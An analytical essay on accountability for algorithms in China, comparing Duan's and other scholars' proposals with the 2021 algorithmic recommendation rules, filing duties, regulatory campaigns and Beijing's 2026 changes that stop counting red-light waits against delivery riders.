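A person refused by one bank can try another, but, as Zhang Haizhu points out, people can't opt out of the algorithms their government uses. He adds that officials may welcome such systems because, if a decision goes wrong, they can show that they followed the software's advice. Where a private company runs the system, a welfare office can have the same gap in accountability as the bank.

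In 智能社会研究, Wang calls for an "iron cage" around public power and similar cages around large platforms and technology itself. Each would rest on public solidarity, law, morality and technology. For platforms, his measures include antitrust action, digital taxes and turning private platforms into public ones. Making platforms public would give the state more to control, so the cage around public power would matter more. But Wang expects fine-grained data to weaken solidarity, one of that cage's supports.

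Zhang and Li think ethical norms are not enough for government systems, and they call for political control that includes public supervision at every stage, from design to use. Duan's diagnosis also covers the state, but a diagnosis alone doesn't establish a supervisor able to stop it. Such a supervisor would need access to a government agency's data, the power to suspend its system, and a budget the agency doesn't control.

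### Bringing affected people into design

All these checks examine a system that others have already designed. Zhang Haizhu would involve the people it affects much earlier. He prefers "society in the loop" to the "human in the loop" that engineers often speak of, who is usually a technical expert. Front-line officials, journalists, social scientists and ordinary users would take part alongside the engineers, with government leading the process for public systems. The participants would first ask whether the problem needs an algorithm at all. They would then help choose its aims, including which definition of fairness to use, and stay involved as the data is selected and labelled and the model is built, tested and later revised.

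This fits Duan's diagnosis better than an explanation after the event, because people can give their reasons before a system tries to infer them. A nurse could tell the bank's designers that she pays her bills at 3 a.m. because that is when her shift ends. She needs no statistical skill to tell them this, and they might never have thought of that explanation themselves.

There is less evidence that participation changes systems. Zhang Haizhu cites an open online forum run by the European Union, citizens' juries in Britain, and talks in Shanghai in 2022 at which food-delivery riders gave their views on the platform's algorithm. He connects the talks with the principle of 算法取中, under which a platform uses a middle value instead of the most demanding one. He considers the results of such schemes fairly clear, but gives no figures for how much more time riders had to deliver a meal. If a forum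 only collects opinions, the designer can also ignore them.

Zhang and Li recognise that ordinary people may lack the skills or the channels to take part, and that disadvantaged groups may have no voice because they don't know an algorithm is involved. Some users who do know resist outside those channels by hiding data, choosing carefully what they click on or moving to another platform. Riders have more leverage than most because they work for the same company and can log off together. Borrowers who have been refused loans usually don't know each other, and the bank has already decided it can do without them, so their objections will have little effect unless a regulator requires the bank to answer them.

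## China's recommendation rules compared with Duan's proposals

Chinese regulators already have some power to make companies answer for their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on 27 August 2021 and accepted comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). It issued the final Recommendation Provisions on 31 December 2021 with the industry and information technology ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the final text in Chinese and English.

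Duan is not known to have commented on the draft or final rules, so this section compares them with his published views. In November 2022, China Daily's *Quotable quotes from tech moguls at 2022 World Internet Conference* (2022) quoted him more generally on the "unprecedented value conflicts" that data and algorithms had caused.

### What the rules cover

Under Article 2, the Provisions apply to internet services in mainland China that use any of five kinds of algorithm to provide information to users:

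- generation or synthesis, such as software that writes text or makes videos
- personalised recommendation, such as a feed of short videos
- ranking and selection, such as a list of popular searches
- search filtering
- dispatch and decision-making, such as software that assigns meals to delivery riders

The rules cover more than their name suggests, but not every system Duan worries about. A bank that scores a loan application on its own computers is not obviously providing information to users, so the rules might not help the woman whose bank refused her a 50,000 yuan loan.

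### Duties and penalties

Articles 16 to 22 contain the main protections for individuals, and Article 24 covers algorithm filing. The Provisions set their own fine for violating some of these articles. For the others, Article 32 leaves regulators to apply whatever other laws and regulations exist.

| Article | What the provider must do | Fine in the Provisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Tell users clearly about the recommendation service, and publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Yes |
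| 17 | Offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or a convenient off switch; let users choose or delete tags about themselves; explain and answer for uses with a major effect on their rights | Yes |
| 18 | Keep harmful material away from minors and not lead them into internet addiction | No |
| 19 | Adapt services to older people's needs and watch for fraud | No |
| 20 | Protect workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that set orders, pay, hours, rewards and penalties | No |
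| 21 | Not use customers' preferences or habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or terms | No |
| 22 | Provide a convenient complaints channel with stated time limits | Yes |
| 24 | File details of the algorithm, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people | Yes |

The fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. It applies only where no law or administrative regulation already covers the breach, and only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, called the draft's maximum of 30,000 yuan minimal for companies with billions in turnover. Even the final maximum of 100,000 yuan comes to only a tenth of a fen per user for a platform with 100 million users. Regulators must also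 order a fined company to suspend information updates, which would hurt a news or video app much more than the fine.

### Official values and control of information

Several other articles have little to do with protecting users. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the official phrase for uplifting content. Article 11 requires them to do so on front pages, in popular searches and selected topics, and in pop-up windows. Under Article 13, online news services need a licence and may carry news only from state-approved organisations. Article 9 requires providers to stop transmitting unlawful information, keep records and report it to the authorities.

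Creemers notes that China already had censorship to remove material and propaganda to supply it. The draft also covered which material people see first, which matters more when there is too much to read. Some of the draft's rules may also help users, such as Article 14's ban on fake likes and manipulating search rankings. But Article 14 also bans using algorithms to influence online opinion, and Article 11 requires companies to display officially favoured material prominently.

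Under the Provisions, users can turn off recommendations based on their own habits, but no article allows them to turn off the official selection on the front page. The Provisions limit companies' freedom to steer users but give the state a larger part in steering them, which is awkward for anyone who shares Duan's objection to steering people.

### Where the rules fall short of Duan's concerns

The Provisions come closest to Duan's call for accountable governance in the powers they give outsiders. Under Article 28, regulators can assess an algorithm's security, require technical help and data from the company, and set a deadline for correcting problems. Article 30 lets anyone report a breach to regulators. A company therefore has to answer to someone other than its own managers, at least when regulators choose to use their powers.

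The rules do less to correct misreadings of users than they seem to. Deleting a tag such as "likes gambling" removes one wrong guess, but Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another of DigiChina's experts, observed that tags played only a small part in what the video app Douyin showed people. What people watched, and for how long, mattered at least as much. Douyin's sister app TikTok already let users download such data, as a spreadsheet with thousands of rows. Toner also described the draft as letting users edit their tags, but the final text mentions only choosing or deleting them. Editing would have been closer to the correction Duan has in mind, because it would let a person replace the system's guess with her own account.

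The off switch deals more directly with steering. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, found that the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao had both added one by about the time the rules took effect. But in *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, translated by the American think tank CSIS, Xiong writes that the switches in several major apps took some effort to find, even for someone looking for them. Xiong suggests that apps ask for users' express permission before personalising anything. That would help because most people keep the default setting. Turning off recommendations would still provide only part of what Duan's criticism of surveillance would call for, because Article 17 requires the company to stop the recommendation service but doesn't mention recording what the user does.

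Article 8 bans models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so it would cover the betting app that makes its offers after midnight. It also requires companies to review their models, data and results regularly. In his 2022 article, Duan calls for an "ethical reflection arc" that can restrict and correct the abuse of machine cognition, and these reviews could be part of it. But the company reviews itself, and Xiong doubts that regulators can easily tell whether it has done this properly. Regulators can show that a company's content checks failed by finding one banned video, but a harmful recommendation pattern may show up only across many users over a long time. Regulators could look for such patterns using dummy accounts like those Liu Heqing and Liang Yucheng used, without relying on the company's report.

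The rules do very little about information cocoons. Article 12 encourages platforms to remove duplicate items and break up runs of similar ones. (The English version mistranslates 去重, "removing duplicates", as "de-weighting".) In the feed that reached 77% sports after three rounds, breaking up the runs would space out the sports items without reducing their number. Article 12 is also missing from both lists of punishable breaches, so a platform can ignore it without penalty.

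The final version of the Provisions protects people less against bias than the draft did. According to DigiChina's list of changes, Article 10 lost its ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Article 21 still forbids unreasonable differences in price and other terms of trade, but this rule wouldn't help a woman whom a recruitment site ranks below less qualified men. The Provisions also give users no part in designing a system and no right to have a person rather than an algorithm make a decision, although China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse some fully automated decisions.

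A right to an explanation can also fail in practice. Article 17 requires companies to explain uses of algorithms that have a major effect on users and bear liability "according to the law", which leaves much of the substance to other laws. The problems with evidence that Liu Xinyu described to Xinmin Weekly remained a year after the Provisions took effect.

### Algorithms used by public bodies

The largest gap concerns government use of algorithms. Duan criticizes states as well as companies, but Creemers wrote that the draft was not intended to address government bodies' use of algorithms. He saw this as part of a wider trend in Chinese legislation to give people more rights as consumers and employees while avoiding strong, enforceable rights against the state. The final version added agencies to supervise companies but did not add duties for agencies that use algorithms themselves.

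A resident whom a welfare office's software wrongly marks as a fraud risk therefore can't use Article 17 to demand an explanation. Other administrative law may help her, but in 2025 Zhang Qingbo was still proposing that automated government systems inform people of their procedural rights and let them give officials their side. Duan's concern about surveillance also applies to the supervisors. Article 28 requires companies to keep network logs and provide data for inspections. Article 29 forbids inspectors to disclose private information unlawfully, but no article creates an independent body to check how they use the data.

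### Filing and public disclosure

Algorithm filing could give outsiders some of the information they lack. Within ten working days of starting a service, a provider must submit details including the service's field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. Under Article 25, if the documents are complete, the regulator must register the filing within thirty working days and issue a number, which the provider must display with a link to the public information. The number doesn't mean that anyone has approved the algorithm, because the service is already running by then and registration depends only on whether the documents are complete.

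The duty to file also depends more on political influence than on harm to individuals. A service must file if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 23 classifies providers partly by how much they interfere in users' behaviour, which is very close to Duan's concern, but that factor doesn't decide who has to file.

Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, finds that scholars still dispute the legal status of filing, that the limits of what providers must submit are unclear, and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for public disclosure. The lack of disclosure matters most for Duan's purposes, because the regulator may learn a good deal from a company's self-assessment, but users see only the public page, which the company drafts. Fixing this has become more important because later Chinese rules on generative AI, synthetic media and AI labels all refer back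 to the same filing duty, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners.

### Campaigns and the 2025 standard

Regulators have also relied on campaigns that press many companies to correct the same problem at once. The internet regulator ran one on algorithms in 2022. In *算法悖论与制度因应*, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) reported a large survey of Chinese users. People were very concerned about algorithmic risks, but they weighed this concern against the convenience of recommendations, and their behaviour often didn't match it. This is a problem for rules that depend on users finding a switch or deleting tags, because even worried users may not bother.

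A later campaign focused on information cocoons. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) reported in May 2025 that several platforms had begun overhauling their algorithms in response, and that Douyin had added a feature for evaluating content preferences. Platforms evidently respond to pressure from the regulator, but a new feature doesn't show whether their users now see a wider range of views. The regulator doesn't seem to regard the job as finished, since MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* describes plans for stronger oversight in the year after a campaign.

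The Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), a standard for managing platforms' recommendation algorithms, on 24 November 2025. It took effect a month later. Article 5 of the Provisions encourages this kind of industry standard, but companies adopt such standards voluntarily, and publication does not show that they follow it.

Outside commentators still see shortcomings. In *算法偏误的公共治理*, Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025) judge that government, business and civil society have all made some effort against algorithmic bias, but that these efforts are limited in breadth, depth and durability. In *效率之外，算法的伦理之思* (Zhejiang Daily, November 2026), an associate professor at Fudan University wrote that a slight change to one weight can redirect what a platform distributes, often without users' knowledge. The article is commentary rather than measurement, but it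 describes much the same ignorance that Article 16 was supposed to reduce more than four years earlier.

### Delivery riders and red lights

The clearest recent change is in food delivery. Article 20 had required better algorithms for workers since March 2022, but China Labour Bulletin's *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023) said that officials had been late to regulate the industry and that companies had responded passively. On 13 August 2026, at a meeting organised by Beijing's market regulator, Meituan, Taobao's instant-delivery service and JD promised to stop counting time at red lights against riders. This change is consistent with Article 20, but China Youth Daily's *多家平台将率先在京落地“红灯停表”* (2026) credits the meeting and doesn't mention the Provisions, so it doesn't show that Article 20 caused the change.

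The platforms also promised to calculate delivery times for electric bikes at an average speed of no more than 15 km/h. At that speed, a three-kilometre trip takes twelve minutes. One rider said in Economic Daily's *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单* (2026) that some red lights last three minutes, so under the old system a single light could use up a quarter of that time. Meituan now combines live traffic-light data from the authorities with the rider's position, route and orders, and adds the wait to the deadline of every order he is carrying. The customer's estimated delivery time stays the same because, Meituan says, it already allowed for delays.

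*等红灯不计入外卖配送时长 北京部分区域9月试运行* (刘, 2026) reported that trials of a function excluding red-light waits from delivery times would start in parts of Beijing in September and later spread across the city. The function was already working by 18 August, when China Youth Daily's *三家平台上线红灯停表* (2026) described following a rider through two deliveries and three red lights. The system deducted more than four minutes of waiting from his delivery time. In Beijing Daily's *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026), a Meituan rider said a month into the trial that he had gained seven or eight minutes by mid-afternoon and no longer had to run up stairs.

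These reports show that the function works for some riders in the trial areas, but there is much less evidence of its wider effects. Meituan says that most customers have noticed no difference and some riders are completing more orders, but it gives no figures. In September, Meituan had still only promised to expand the function across Beijing and to reward riders in more than 200 cities for not running red lights.

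The change corrects a misreading of the kind Duan describes, since under the old timing a rider who obeyed the law was counted as slow. Riders also had some say in the change. Gao Feng, a rider who sits in Beijing's municipal congress, took part in the August meeting and asked the platforms to listen more to riders. But Meituan gives the extra time only when a rider has the company's own navigation switched on, to confirm that he is waiting at the light. Experienced riders who know the streets often leave it off and get no extra time.

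Meituan also monitors riders for running red lights, riding against traffic and speeding. Riders with too many violations must attend in-person training, which can take one or two hours including travel, and anyone who skips it can't accept orders the following week. Safer riding is a good reason for some monitoring. But a rider who wants credit for stopping has to let the platform track him more closely, and the platform still decides how to use what it records.
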